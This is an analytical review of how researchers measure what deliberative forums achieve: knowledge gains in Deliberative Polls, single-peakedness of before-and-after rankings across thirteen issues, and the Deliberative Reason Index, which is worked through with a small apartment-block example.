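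Finally, the people who attend differ somewhat from the full group that researchers first interviewed. On five of the eight questions, people who would later attend the Manchester weekend were already 7 to 11 points more likely than the others to answer correctly. Comparing everyone's first interviews with the attendees' questionnaires from the end of the weekend would therefore exaggerate the gain. On life sentences, a rise of 38 points would appear to be about 42. Researchers avoid this by comparing participants only with their own earlier answers, but that doesn't show how much the people who stayed at home would have learned if they had attended. Control groups also lose members. In Europolis, only 729 of the original 1,300 answered the final questionnaire.

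### Why researchers use final knowledge

Because of the ceiling on test scores, many studies of how learning affects people's opinions use the final knowledge score instead of the measured gain, and treat those who finish with high scores as the ones who learned most. Luskin, Helfer and Sood defend this practice mathematically. Under their assumptions, final knowledge always rises with true learning, but the measured gain can fall as true learning rises.

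The choice between measured gain and final knowledge as the measure of learning greatly affects the results. Luskin, Helfer and Sood related learning to opinion change in six analyses of the Australian and Manchester polls. Final knowledge had a significant effect in five of the analyses, but measured gain did in only one. They conclude that gain is a poor measure of learning. A sceptic could conclude instead that the final score reflects something other than learning.

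The model depends heavily on the assumption that true knowledge after the event is a fixed multiple of true knowledge before it, X₂ = βX₁, where β is greater than 1. The amount learned is then (β − 1)X₁, so a person who starts with twice as much knowledge also learns twice as much. The assumption has some support, since psychologists have found that people absorb new information more easily when they already know something about the subject. But if it holds, initial knowledge, final knowledge and learning are exactly proportional, so no analysis could tell them apart. The assumption would also be false for a poll that mainly helped the least informed catch up, an outcome organisers might well hope for.

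For the Manchester data, Luskin and colleagues report in a footnote that initial knowledge predicts opinion change essentially as well as final knowledge does, and that they prefer final knowledge for "theoretical/rhetorical reasons". Their result may therefore mean that people who learned more changed their minds more, but it could equally mean that people who already followed the news did, perhaps because they found the arguments easier to use. This ambiguity is less of a problem for List and colleagues, who say that measured gain gives essentially the same results when they relate knowledge to single-peakedness.

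### Whether learning changes opinions

Luskin and his co-authors combined the Manchester participants' answers into five scales, covering punishment, the police, the rights of suspects, self-protection and the social causes of crime. On a scale from 0 to 100, average opinion moved 3 to 6 points. Participants became less supportive of prison, for example, although large majorities still wanted to bring back the death penalty.

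On four of the five scales, people with higher final knowledge scores moved further in the same direction as the group. Someone with all seven answers right moved roughly 7 to 10 points further than someone with none right, and a more typical difference of three correct answers went with 3 or 4 points. On the fifth scale, about social causes of crime such as parents spending too little time with their children, knowledge made no difference. Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, say that in earlier Deliberative Polls, too, the people who knew most at the end generally changed their views the most.

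Europolis is an exception. After discussing immigration and climate change, its participants were more liberal on immigration, greener on climate change and more favourable to the European Union. Sanders tried to explain these changes by what participants had learned, how good they thought their group's discussion was, whether they moved towards their group's average, and how useful they had found the experts, politicians, documents and informal conversations. Gains in knowledge had no significant effect on any of the eight attitudes. When Sanders used final knowledge instead, it had one significant effect, a negative one on how important people thought immigration was. Across all the explanations, four of the 72 effects Sanders tested were significant, about as many as chance alone would produce.

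Timing may explain part of the disagreement. Luskin and his co-authors analysed the Manchester participants' answers from the end of the weekend, whereas Sanders analysed answers from about two months later, when some of the changes had begun to fade. The two analyses also adjust for different factors. Neither poll randomly assigned people to learn more or less, so both rely on comparing people who may differ in other ways.

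Learning might also push people in opposite directions. The political scientist John Zaller found that new knowledge can strengthen the views people already hold. If so, learning would make supporters of immigration more supportive and opponents more opposed, and its average effect would be close to zero. Sanders thinks the results favour this account, although they would look much the same if learning had no effect on anyone. The Manchester analysis has the opposite weakness. It counts learning as a cause of change only when informed people move the same way as everyone else, but two people can learn the same fact about the cost of prisons and reasonably draw different conclusions.

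### Learning without deliberation

People can learn facts without discussing them with other citizens. Lennart Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, ran a series of randomised trials with 2,858 people. Some researched political issues by talking to an AI chatbot and others by searching the internet. Both methods made people more likely to believe true statements and less likely to believe false ones, to about the same extent.

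The trials did not include a mini-public, so they cannot show whether a weekend of discussion teaches people more than an hour with a search engine. They do show that a rise in knowledge is not a sign that deliberation has taken place. If higher quiz scores were enough to make someone's opinions a better guide, an evening of reading could do that too, for a tiny fraction of what a Deliberative Poll costs. Evidence that the poll does something more has to come from another marker.

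*Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) uses the before-and-after design to study chatbot conversations in the United States and India. Participants answer questions about issues such as crime rates and air quality, and separately rate how confident they are that they understand the issue. Deliberation researchers could also measure both knowledge and confidence, because someone who leaves a discussion much more confident but no better informed may be a worse guide than before.

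### Who chooses the facts

Somebody has to decide which facts a well-informed person should know. Luskin, Helfer and Sood define true knowledge as the share of all knowable, relevant facts that a person knows, and they estimate that there are at least hundreds of thousands of such facts about politics. A seven-question quiz is far from a random sample of them. Question writers can only ask about what they know, and they prefer easy questions because otherwise almost everyone would score close to zero.

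Easy questions can still favour one side. In Manchester, by far the largest gains came on the two statements about how many people Britain imprisons. Both facts are most useful to someone arguing for less prison, and Luskin and colleagues suggest that such facts gave supporters of tougher sentences "some pause". Other question writers could have asked how many burglars reoffend within a year of release, or how many offences the average burglar commits before being caught. Those facts would be just as relevant, and participants who learned them might have moved the other way. The statement about the largest prison population could also have been worded differently, since a country's total depends partly on how many people live there.

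This bias needn't be deliberate. Sanders found that none of the other explanations accounted for the changes in Europolis, and suggests that the organisers may have influenced participants without meaning to. Liberal-minded academics generally organise such events, and their outlook could affect the whole weekend. Sanders proposes running otherwise identical polls with a different tone. Researchers could also vary the factual material, giving some groups a booklet and quiz written by supporters of tougher sentences and others a set written by opponents. If both groups learned equally well but ended up with different opinions, both results would count as improvements under the knowledge marker.

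The disputed facts are often the ones that matter most. The Manchester questionnaire also included the statements that prison makes people more likely to become hardened criminals and that some people's need for illegal drugs is a major cause of crime. Agreement with both rose. Luskin and his co-authors called these "empirical premises" and analysed them alongside opinions, because they are more debatable than the size of the prison population. That is sensible for a quiz that needs right answers, but a participant deciding whether to send more burglars to prison needs a view on what prison does to them, and the knowledge index does not measure whether that view became more accurate.

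## Single-peakedness in before-and-after rankings

List and colleagues were the first to test on real rankings whether deliberation raises S, the largest share of a group whose rankings are all single-peaked along the same ordering of the options. A factual quiz cannot show whether people who learn more also come to rank the options in a more orderly way, so the study used nine Deliberative Polls whose participants had ranked three or more options before and after deliberating.

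The nine polls covered thirteen issues. Texas electricity companies commissioned six of the polls, which asked how to meet the demand for power. In most of them the options were conservation, new fossil-fuel plants, new renewable plants, and buying electricity from elsewhere. Three of the six also asked participants to rank broader goals, such as keeping costs down, protecting the environment and creating jobs. A national poll in Australia dealt with the head of state, and one in Britain dealt with the future of the monarchy. The ninth poll, held around New Haven in Connecticut, covered the local airport and the sharing of property-tax revenue between towns.

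On revenue sharing, for example, participants ranked full local control, voluntary agreements between towns, state incentives to share, and a state requirement to share. They named their first, second and third choices, and the researchers inferred the fourth.

### Results on the thirteen issues

List and colleagues sorted the issues by salience, meaning how much public attention each had received before the poll. They also recorded whether the best-fitting line and the Condorcet winner changed.

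| Issue | Salience | Options | S before | S after | Change | New line? | New winner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity policy, Southwestern Electric Power | Low | 4 | 0.405 | 0.556 | +0.151 | No | Yes |
| Electricity policy, Central Power and Light | Low | 4 | 0.389 | 0.519 | +0.130 | Yes | Yes |
| Electricity policy, West Texas Utilities | Low | 4 | 0.374 | 0.496 | +0.122 | Yes | No |
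| Electricity policy, Entergy | Low | 4 | 0.640 | 0.691 | +0.051 | Yes | Yes |
| Electricity policy, Houston Lighting & Power | Low | 4 | 0.521 | 0.677 | +0.156 | No | No |
| Electricity policy, Southwestern Public Service | Low | 4 | 0.559 | 0.649 | +0.090 | Yes | No |
| Revenue sharing, New Haven | Low | 4 | 0.515 | 0.803 | +0.288 | No | Yes |
| Electricity goals, Southwestern Electric Power | Moderate | 5 | 0.237 | 0.362 | +0.125 | Yes | Yes |
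| Electricity goals, Central Power and Light | Moderate | 4 | 0.444 | 0.579 | +0.135 | Yes | Yes |
| Electricity goals, West Texas Utilities | Moderate | 5 | 0.243 | 0.330 | +0.087 | Yes | Yes |
| Airport, New Haven | High | 3 | 0.773 | 0.811 | +0.038 | No | No |
| Head of state, Australia | High | 3 | 0.828 | 0.776 | −0.052 | Yes | Yes |
| Monarchy, Britain | High | 3 | 0.651 | 0.647 | −0.004 | No | No |

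S rose on eleven of the thirteen issues, and the average change across all thirteen was an increase of 0.101. The clearest case was revenue sharing, where 68 of the 132 participants had rankings that fit the line from local control to compulsory sharing before the weekend, and 106 did afterwards.

Every issue had a Condorcet winner both before and after deliberation, so it removed no majority cycles in these polls. That isn't surprising, because even if everyone in a very large group ranked the options at random, the group would lack a Condorcet winner only about 9% of the time with three options and 25% with five, as List and colleagues noted in a 2006 version of the paper. The higher scores therefore add protection against a problem that none of these groups had. But the winner changed on eight issues, so a decision-maker following the later rankings would often have chosen a different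 option.

### Participants without a favourite

Three of the Texas groups started with scores of 0.374, 0.389 and 0.405 on electricity policy, barely above 0.333, the lowest score possible when everyone ranks all four options. About 230 people ranking four options at random would score roughly 0.38. Even after deliberation, only about half of the participants in these three polls fit the best line.

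One reason for the low starting scores is that many participants named no single favourite. In the Southwestern Electric Power poll, List and colleagues report first choices for only 149 of the 232 participants before deliberation, but for 224 afterwards. Some of the others may have liked two options equally, and some may not have answered.

The denominator of S includes all 232 participants, even those with no favourite, whose rankings cannot be single-peaked under the paper's definition. S can therefore rise simply because more participants form a favourite. The last two columns of the next table exclude participants who had no favourite at the time.

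| Electricity policy | Had a favourite, before → after | Fit the best line, before → after | Share of those with a favourite, before | Share of those with a favourite, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southwestern Electric Power | 149 → 224 | 94 → 129 | 63% | 58% |
| Central Power and Light | 146 → 206 | 84 → 112 | 58% | 54% |
| West Texas Utilities | 156 → 225 | 86 → 114 | 55% | 51% |

In all three polls S rose by more than 0.12, but among people with a favourite, the share whose rankings fit the line fell slightly. Across all thirteen issues, counting only people with a favourite cuts the average rise from 0.101 to about 0.05. On revenue sharing, which had the largest rise, the share still climbs from 57% to 82%.

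This correction is rough. The people who found a favourite during the weekend may be harder to fit on a line than those who arrived with one. If so, the falls in the table do not mean that anyone's existing ranking became less orderly. Supporters of deliberation would also count gaining a first favourite as progress, but this differs from bringing conflicting rankings onto a shared line, and S combines the two. A looser score, such as the single-plateaued version Rafiee Rad and Roy used in their simulations, would count at least some of the people who like two options equally.

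### Well-known issues

List and colleagues expected S to rise little on well-known issues, because people have already deliberated casually about them a good deal and their rankings should be fairly close to one line before the weekend. The results fit this prediction. On average, S rose by 0.141 on low-salience issues and 0.116 on moderate-salience ones, and fell by 0.006 on high-salience ones.

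However, all three high-salience issues had three options, and the other ten had four or five. The lowest possible score is higher with three options, which leaves less room for scores to rise. List and colleagues therefore recalculated each score as a fraction of the distance from its lowest possible value to 1. On this scale, the average score rose by 0.212 for low-salience issues and 0.149 for moderate-salience issues, and fell by 0.014 for high-salience issues, so the number of options does not seem to explain the pattern.

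But the adjusted scores raise a problem for the reasoning behind the prediction. Before deliberation, the well-known issues averaged 0.268 on this scale and the little-known ones 0.229. Years of public debate had apparently left the British and Australian participants only slightly closer to a shared line than Texans who had seldom thought about power plants. Scores on the well-known issues did not rise after deliberation, even though nearly three quarters of the scale was still above them.

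List and colleagues also relied on judgment to sort the issues by salience, rather than counting newspaper articles or asking participants how much they had heard about each issue. They classed the electricity goals as moderately salient because people usually give some thought to values and goals. They support the sorting with the higher average starting quiz scores on the well-known issues, but participants in the airport discussion began with a lower score than those in the Southwestern Electric Power poll. Leaving out people without a favourite also changes the order of the groups. The average rise is then about 0.05 for low salience and 0.11 for moderate salience, with almost no change for high salience.

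List and colleagues also predicted that S would rise more when the options have a natural order. Revenue sharing, which runs from no sharing to compulsory sharing, had the largest rise among the ten less salient issues. The airport, where the choice was between more flights, the same number or none, had the largest rise among the three well-known ones. This is suggestive, but it relies on one issue in each group, and they call their own assessments of naturalness "rough and relative". They also added this prediction after the 2006 version, which already contained the predictions about salience and learning.

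List and colleagues argue that deliberation can be valuable even if it only helps on issues that few people follow, because salience is different from importance. Many important issues receive less attention at any given moment than some frivolous ones. Their argument responds to Riker, who thought cycles made democracy less meaningful and accepted that discussion could produce a shared dimension, but only on "issues of minor importance".

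### When the line changes

The Australian poll had the largest fall in S, but the change is hard to describe as a loss of order. The options were a republic with a directly elected president, a republic with a president appointed by parliament, and keeping the Queen. Before deliberation, the elected president was in the middle of the best line. Afterwards, the appointed president was in the middle, between the elected president and the Queen.

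The later line clearly orders the options by how directly citizens choose their head of state, as List and colleagues note. It is hard to say what the earlier line would measure. The appointed president, the proposal in the 1999 referendum, also replaced the elected president as the Condorcet winner. Among people with a favourite, its share of first choices rose from 21% to 64%. Yet S fell from 0.828 to 0.776, because fewer people fit the new line than had fit the old one.

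Something similar happened among the less knowledgeable half of the New Haven participants discussing the airport. Their best line before the discussion was maintain, expand, end, which puts more flights between the present service and no service. Afterwards it was the natural order of expand, maintain, end, but S fell from 0.787 to 0.754. List and colleagues explain that when a group adopts a new line, many people may keep rankings that fit only the old one. S may then fall for a while even if the group is coming to understand the issue better.

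These cases weaken S as a marker, because a group's score can rise on a meaningless line and can fall while its members are switching to a sensible one.

### Disagreement about the best option

People's rankings would also fit one line better if everyone simply came to want the same thing. To rule this out, List and colleagues measured substantive agreement with an index, A, based on first choices. They take the share of people who put each option first, square each share, and add up the results:

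A = (n₁/n)² + (n₂/n)² + … + (n_k/n)²

Here n₁ is the number of people whose favourite is the first option, and n is the number who named any favourite. A is 1 if everyone has the same favourite and 1/k if the k options are equally popular. In the Southwestern Electric Power poll, the first choices before deliberation were 25 for conservation, 16 for fossil-fuel plants, 103 for wind or solar plants and 5 for buying electricity, so A was 0.519. After deliberation they were 115, 29, 65 and 15, and A was 0.369. Many participants had moved from wind and solar power to conservation, and the group was more divided than before.

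Across the thirteen issues, A fell by 0.046 on average and rose on only four. Issues with larger rises in S tended to have larger falls in A (correlation −0.308). List and colleagues conclude that as participants' favourites diverge, they tend to agree more on what divides them.

The results are too weak to support that claim. A correlation of this size across thirteen cases could easily arise by chance. Nearly all of the average fall in A also comes from electricity policy in the three polls where many people had no favourite at first. A fell by 0.150, 0.158 and 0.267 in those cases, and hardly changed on average across the other ten issues. The results do show that S can rise without more people agreeing on a favourite, which is the main thing List and colleagues needed to establish.

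They do not rule out growing agreement about the worst options, because A ignores everything below first place. Suppose 100 people all rank wind power first and rank conservation, fossil-fuel plants and bought electricity below it in random order. A is 1, and S is about 0.5. After a discussion, everyone agrees that wind power and conservation are the two best options, but they split evenly on which is best and on which of the other two is worst. A falls to 0.5, and S rises to 1 because all the rankings fit the line fossil fuel, wind, conservation, bought electricity. They fit it without people having agreed on a dimension, because everyone agrees which two options are bad and those two are at the ends of the line.

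In three of the Texas polls, the best line after deliberation had this shape, with fossil-fuel plants at one end, bought electricity at the other and the two green options between them. List and colleagues suggest that the electricity policies could plausibly be ordered from environmental to economic benefits, but that order would put both green options at one end. At least part of the alignment in these polls may therefore be substantive agreement that the index cannot detect.

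### Learning or copying

Participants could also have raised S by copying party leaders or other prominent people whose own rankings fit a line. With three options, a group that copied two parties would score a perfect 1 whatever the parties' rankings were. Two rankings can put at most two different options last, so an option that neither puts last can go in the middle of the line.

In 2006 List and colleagues called copying "less normatively valuable" than meta-agreement because it takes only shallow learning and thought. They tested for it by dividing participants according to how much they knew at the end. In the Texas polls, for example, the more knowledgeable participants were those who answered at least four of the five factual questions correctly. The comparison covers the ten issues that had a quiz.

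| Salience | Average change in S, more knowledgeable | Average change in S, less knowledgeable |
|---|---|---|
| Low (4 issues) | +0.209 | +0.133 |
| Moderate (3 issues) | +0.130 | +0.103 |
| High (3 issues) | +0.081 | −0.106 |
| All ten | +0.147 | +0.052 |

S rose on every issue among the more knowledgeable, and on every issue it changed more favourably for them than for the less knowledgeable. This pattern is impressively regular, although the ten issues are not independent tests, because three of the polls each asked the same Texans about two issues. On the seven less salient issues, however, S rose about two thirds as much among the less knowledgeable as among the more knowledgeable, so their rise apparently did not depend on doing well in the quiz.

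The gap between the two groups in the table could come from participants copying a party rather than thinking for themselves. People have to know what a party wants before they can copy it, and those who know are likely to do well on a political quiz. The gap could also arise if knowledgeable people are more likely to settle on a favourite.

List and colleagues have a partial answer. If the more knowledgeable group consisted of people who had always followed politics and copied political leaders, their rankings should have been much more orderly than the other group's from the start. But their average score was only 0.026 higher before deliberation and 0.121 higher afterwards, so most of the difference arose between the two surveys. Parties probably also offered few ready-made rankings on a subject such as revenue sharing between towns. However, participants could have picked up such rankings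 during the weekend, since they spent part of it listening to experts and policymakers who took sides.

To separate the explanations, researchers would need to know why people ranked the options as they did. They could ask participants to place each option on a scale from cheap to expensive, or check whether their final rankings matched those of a speaker they admired. The study had only rankings and quiz answers. Its conclusion that the effect is not "just a matter of thoughtless cue-taking" is reasonable, but it leaves open how much of the rise came from copying. Ottonelli and Porello also accept that the studies seem to show rankings moving closer to single-peakedness, but they deny that meta-agreement explains the change.

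### How far the nine polls generalise

Nobody knows exactly how much S varies by chance between samples, because the best line also depends on the sample. As a rough guide, List and colleagues calculated margins of error as if that line had been fixed in advance. By this standard, the rise was statistically significant on nine issues, all of the less salient ones except Entergy's electricity policies. The rise of 0.288 on revenue sharing has an estimated standard error of 0.056, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The rise of 0.090 in the Southwestern Public Service poll, with a standard error of 0.046, is barely significant.

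They also assumed that the first and second scores vary independently. This probably makes the margins too wide, since the same people answered both times. Choosing the best line after seeing the rankings inflates S, but it should inflate low scores more than high ones, because the choice depends more on chance when no line clearly fits best. So for complete rankings, these statistical shortcuts are more likely to hide a real rise in S than to produce a false one.

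The narrow range of subjects is a bigger limitation. Nine of the thirteen issues concern electricity in Texas. On the other four, the average rise is about 0.07, and almost all of it comes from the 132 people who discussed revenue sharing in New Haven. The evidence that deliberation aligns rankings on subjects other than electricity therefore rests almost entirely on one poll.

Few of the polls had a comparison group. In Australia, researchers questioned 227 people from the original sample who had not attended, as well as a new random sample of 3,439 people just after the referendum. In both groups, the elected president remained the Condorcet winner and the best line did not change. This is good evidence that the Australian event changed its participants' rankings, but S fell there, so it cannot confirm that deliberation raises S. For the rise on revenue sharing, List and colleagues rely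 on a randomised comparison within the New Haven poll, which suggests that the discussions at the site caused the rise.

### Replications and later data

No independent team appears to have repeated the study with new before-and-after rankings by late 2026, although Scopus, a database of academic publications, lists 94 works that cite List and colleagues. Farrar and colleagues analysed the New Haven poll in more detail, but the data on the thirteen issues already include its participants. Later work by Rafiee Rad and Roy and by Sahrani used simulations to study how S changes.

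The shortage is surprising, given how many Deliberative Polls there have been. One obstacle is that many questionnaires ask people to rate policies one at a time. Ratings can sometimes be turned into rankings, but policies that a person rates equally are left tied. Sahrani points out that America in One Room, a large American poll covering five policy areas, did not collect full rankings. Sahrani also describes quantitative studies of how opinions shift during deliberation as relatively scarce.

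*Beyond Polarization* (2026), which has the largest recent dataset, measures how far people keep their places relative to one another on each question, not single-peakedness. It analyses two online Deliberative Polls, with 6,342 and 1,529 people across 32 countries, and compares participants with control groups who only filled in the surveys. Its measure is a correlation called Kendall's τ, which is high if the people most in favour of a policy at first are still most in favour at the end. τ was lower among participants than in the control groups on 97% of the questions in the first poll and 93% in the second, so deliberation reshuffled opinions more than answering a survey twice did.

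Opinions can change without fitting a common line any better than before, so this is not a replication, but it does strengthen the case that deliberation changes people's views. In the control groups, answers consistently moved closer together even though nobody had deliberated, so a study without a control group could mistake such convergence for an effect of deliberation. Among participants, opinions converged on some issues and spread out on others. A before-and-after study of rankings would need a similar control group to show how much S changes when people simply answer the same questions again.

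## Meta-consensus in surveys of reasons and preferences

List and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the rise in S came from copying, because they knew how participants ranked the options but not why. In John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer's approach, researchers record both by asking participants to rank the options and rate a set of statements about the issue.

### Three kinds of meta-consensus

*Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals* (Dryzek and Niemeyer, 2006) divides a policy preference into three parts: what someone values, what they believe a policy would do, and how they rank the options. People can disagree about any of these and still reach an agreement about the disagreement, which Dryzek and Niemeyer call meta-consensus.

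Normative meta-consensus means that people recognise each other's values as legitimate, even if they weigh those values differently. In Northern Ireland, for example, someone who feels British can accept that an Irish identity is a reasonable basis for political demands without sharing that identity.

Epistemic meta-consensus means that people accept disputed beliefs as credible and relevant. In *The Ends of Deliberation*, Niemeyer and Dryzek (2007) give the example of residents who say that pollution has damaged their health. Under epistemic meta-consensus, others would consider this claim as valid as epidemiological evidence, even if the two conflict. This is a demanding standard, since the residents may be wrong about the cause. As an example of its absence, Niemeyer and Dryzek cite the American dispute over teaching evolution and creationism.

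Preference meta-consensus is agreement about the choice itself. People may agree on which options are acceptable, as when a constitution rules out laws that violate basic rights. They may also agree on how to order the options, as in List's meta-agreement on a single dimension.

Dryzek and Niemeyer warn that both the content of a meta-consensus and the way a group produced it need scrutiny. Iris Marion Young, one of the critics they discuss, argued that appeals to the common good can push aside the concerns of marginalised people. If the owners in the apartment block agree that noise is a private matter, a tenant who sleeps next to the boiler room loses their best argument before the meeting starts. Chantal Mouffe, another of these critics, held that tolerance can also go too far, because some differences amount to the subordination of one group by another, and people should challenge them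 rather than respect them.

### The Bloomfield Track jury

Niemeyer and Dryzek turned the idea into a measurement with data from a citizens' jury held in 2000. Twelve people spent four days considering the Bloomfield Track, a crudely built road through rainforest in north-eastern Australia. Before and after deliberating, they sorted 42 statements on a nine-point scale from "most disagree" (−4) to "most agree" (4). The researchers had taken the statements from interviews, media coverage and parliamentary reports. One said that erosion from the track was permanently damaging coral reefs, and another that the track gave quick access to remote areas. The jurors also ranked five options.

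| Option | First choice before | First choice after | Last choice before | Last choice after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the track into an ordinary sealed road | 2 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| Cover it in gravel | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Stabilise the steep slopes | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave it as it is | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Close it and restore the forest | 2 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

Before the jury met, stabilising the slopes would have beaten every other option in head-to-head votes, but afterwards closing the track would have.

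The jurors' reasons changed much less than their rankings. The average correlation between two jurors' statement ratings rose from 0.45 to 0.52, while the average correlation between their rankings rose from 0.13 to 0.72. Most jurors had leaned towards conservation from the start. Niemeyer and Dryzek argue that campaigners on both sides had drawn attention away from this common ground with emotive claims about reef damage and isolated communities. Over the four days, the jurors turned against both claims. Average agreement that erosion was damaging the reefs fell from 1.40 to −0.80, and agreement that the track was important for quick access fell from 0.50 to −0.67. The jurors became more worried that the road would open the rainforest to development, and they took account of an existing inland route.

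Niemeyer and Dryzek asked whether the jurors' preferences now followed more closely from their reasons. Their standard, which they call intersubjective rationality, is that two people should agree on what to do if and only if they agree on values and beliefs. For each of the 66 possible pairs of jurors, they plotted agreement on the statements against agreement on the options. The correlation between the two, which they call intersubjective consistency, rose from −0.12 to 0.75.

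Most of this change would not have shown up in S. With the options ordered from most to least vehicle access, nine of the twelve jurors had single-peaked rankings before the jury and ten afterwards.

Niemeyer and Dryzek tested whether the jurors had lacked real opinions at first, as Converse would have suspected, by separating the seven who were mainly conservationists from the other five. If everyone had answered more or less at random, neither group should have shown any internal consistency. They found correlations of about 0.26 among pairs of conservationists and 0.18 among pairs of the others, but −0.27 among mixed pairs, and they conclude that each group already had its own way of connecting reasons to preferences. This evidence is weak, because the correlations within the groups are low and one of them rests on only ten pairs. The rise among mixed pairs, to 0.75, is much clearer.

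Niemeyer and Dryzek themselves point out a flaw in measuring consistency by correlation. If all the jurors agreed about nearly everything, the 66 points would bunch in one corner of the plot, and the correlation could be low even though nobody's preferences conflicted with their reasons. The later index avoids this by measuring how far each pair of jurors is from agreeing equally on reasons and preferences.

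### How researchers compute the Deliberative Reason Index

The index, or DRI, is a single score for a group. Niemeyer and Veri (2022), in their chapter *Deliberative Reason Index*, set out the calculation:

1. Each participant rates the statements, usually 20 to 40 of them, and ranks the options, usually no more than ten. The statements cover the values, beliefs and other reasons that bear on the choice, which the method calls considerations.
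2. For each pair of participants, researchers calculate how similar the two sets of ratings are and, separately, how similar the two rankings are. They use Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two people put everything in the same order and −1 if their orders are exact opposites.
3. They plot the pair as a point and measure its distance from the line on which the two correlations are equal: d = |ρ(rankings) − ρ(ratings)| / √2.
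4. For each person, they average the distances of all the pairs that include that person. If this average is D, the person's score is (λ − 2D) / λ, where λ stands for the largest average distance that is possible in theory.
5. The group's DRI is the average of the personal scores.

Suppose three residents of the apartment block each rate five statements from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). To keep the arithmetic simple, each resident uses every number once.

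| Statement | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly charges should stay as low as possible | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| The building should stop burning fossil fuels | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| The heating should never fail in winter | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| It is worth spending more now to save later | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Noise in the courtyard would bother me | 2 | 5 | 5 |

Ana ranks the heat pump first, the gas boiler second and the repair last. Chloe ranks them in the reverse order. Ben wants to stop burning fossil fuels almost as much as Ana does, but he has heard that heat pumps are loud, so he ranks the gas boiler first, the repair second and the heat pump last. At the meeting he learns that this model is quiet and moves the heat pump up to second place, and nobody changes anything else.

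With five statements, Spearman's correlation is 1 minus the sum of the squared differences divided by 20. Ana's and Ben's ratings differ by 0, 1, 1, 1 and 3, so the squared differences sum to 12 and the correlation is 0.4. With three options, the divisor is 4. Before the meeting, Ana and Ben differ by one place on the repair, one on the gas boiler and two on the heat pump, so the correlation is 1 − 6/4 = −0.5.

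| Pair | Ratings | Rankings before | Gap before | Rankings after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Ana and Chloe | −0.8 | −1 | 0.2 | −1 | 0.2 |
| Ben and Chloe | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.6 |
| Average | | | 0.5 | | 0.3 |

If λ is √2/2, or about 0.71, the square roots cancel and the group's score is 1 minus twice the average gap. The score rises from 0 to 0.4. Ana and Chloe still want opposite things, but this lowers the score only slightly because they also disagree about the reasons.

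Niemeyer and Veri say that λ approaches √2/2 as groups get larger, but they give 0.47 for a group of three, which would change the two scores to −0.5 and 0.1. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, gives the simpler formula, with twice the average gap, for groups of any size. Both sources describe the scale as running from −1 to 1, but small groups can score below −1. If three people gave identical ratings and held the town's cyclical rankings (C-G-W, G-W-C and W-C-G), every gap would be 1.5, and the simpler formula would give −2. Such extreme cases are unlikely, and Niemeyer and Veri report that most real groups score above 0.

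### Results from 19 forums

Niemeyer and colleagues computed the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) before and after deliberation for 19 forums, all in Western countries. Seventeen were mini-publics and two were stakeholder groups. DRI rose in 16 of the 19 forums. The average effect of taking part was 0.113, on a scale where most groups fall between 0 and 1.

The Bloomfield jury, one of the 19, had an unusually large rise, from −0.07 to 0.49. (Niemeyer and Veri's chapter gives −0.02 for the first score.) The effect varied so much between forums that its standard deviation, about 0.16, was larger than the average effect. Flechtner reports a similar average rise of 0.099 (95% interval 0.026 to 0.196) for 407 people in twelve citizens' assemblies. The two sets of forums overlap, so this is not fully independent confirmation.

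Niemeyer and colleagues found that the best predictor of how much a forum improved was group building, meaning activities at the start that prepare people to work together. They graded it on five levels. At the third level, which is the most common, organisers tell participants the rules for a good discussion. At the fourth, participants write their own rules, which in practice always include ideals such as respect and trust. The fifth adds mental training based on mindfulness, and only one forum used it.

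Each step up this group-building scale was associated with a DRI about 0.076 higher. The benefit was clearest on complex issues, such as highly technical or international ones. At lower levels of group building, groups scored lower on more complex issues, but at the highest levels they did not. Longer forums did not score higher, although the researchers had expected them to. On the most complex issues, groups with more direct influence over policy tended to score lower, perhaps because people argued more strategically when more was at stake.

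These comparisons are suggestive, but 19 forums are very few for separating the effects of group building, complexity, duration and influence, especially in combination. The forums also differed in ways that nobody controlled. For example, organisers who let participants write their own rules may also have hired better moderators. The exception is Uppsala Speaks, a Swedish study that compared two levels of group building on the same issue and included a control group, whose DRI did not improve.

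### Conformity and expert influence

A group's views might converge because its members want to fit in. Niemeyer and colleagues reply that conformity should lower DRI, because people would agree more on what to do without agreeing more on the reasons. They add that participants fill in the questionnaires privately and so gain nothing socially by conforming.

The first reply fails for many of the groups they studied. They report that people typically start out agreeing more about considerations than about preferences. In such a group, pressure to agree on preferences is enough to narrow the gap between the two. Suppose every pair in the Bloomfield jury had begun with the jury's average correlations, 0.45 for ratings of considerations and 0.13 for rankings of preferences. The gap would have been 0.32 and the DRI 0.36. If the jurors had then conformed until their rankings correlated at 0.72,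 without changing any ratings, the gap would have shrunk to 0.27 and the DRI would have risen to 0.46. In Flechtner's human data on three topics, agreement on preferences also rose more than agreement on considerations, by 0.104 compared with 0.077. People may have brought their preferences into line with reasons they already shared, but they may also have conformed.

Niemeyer and colleagues have a better argument. In their plots, pairs who continue to disagree about both considerations and preferences also move towards the line of equality. Conformity would not produce that pattern, because it would pull those pairs together on preferences while their reasons still differed. The Bloomfield correlation of 0.75 is also evidence against conformity.

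DRI might also rise without participants working anything out together, if they all learned from the same expert which reasons go with which option. Niemeyer and colleagues think this is unlikely when a forum includes advocates from several sides, because one expert's frame would have to be very comprehensive and persuasive to win everyone over. They report that their own checks found no sign of it. They also say there would be nothing wrong with participants adopting an expert's framework after reflection. That may be true, but participants could give the same questionnaire answers with or without reflection, so the score doesn't show whether the forum led them to reflect.

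They accept that information alone can raise DRI somewhat, and that its effect is hard to isolate when people also deliberate. They estimate that formal deliberation has at least as strong an effect.

### Choosing the statements

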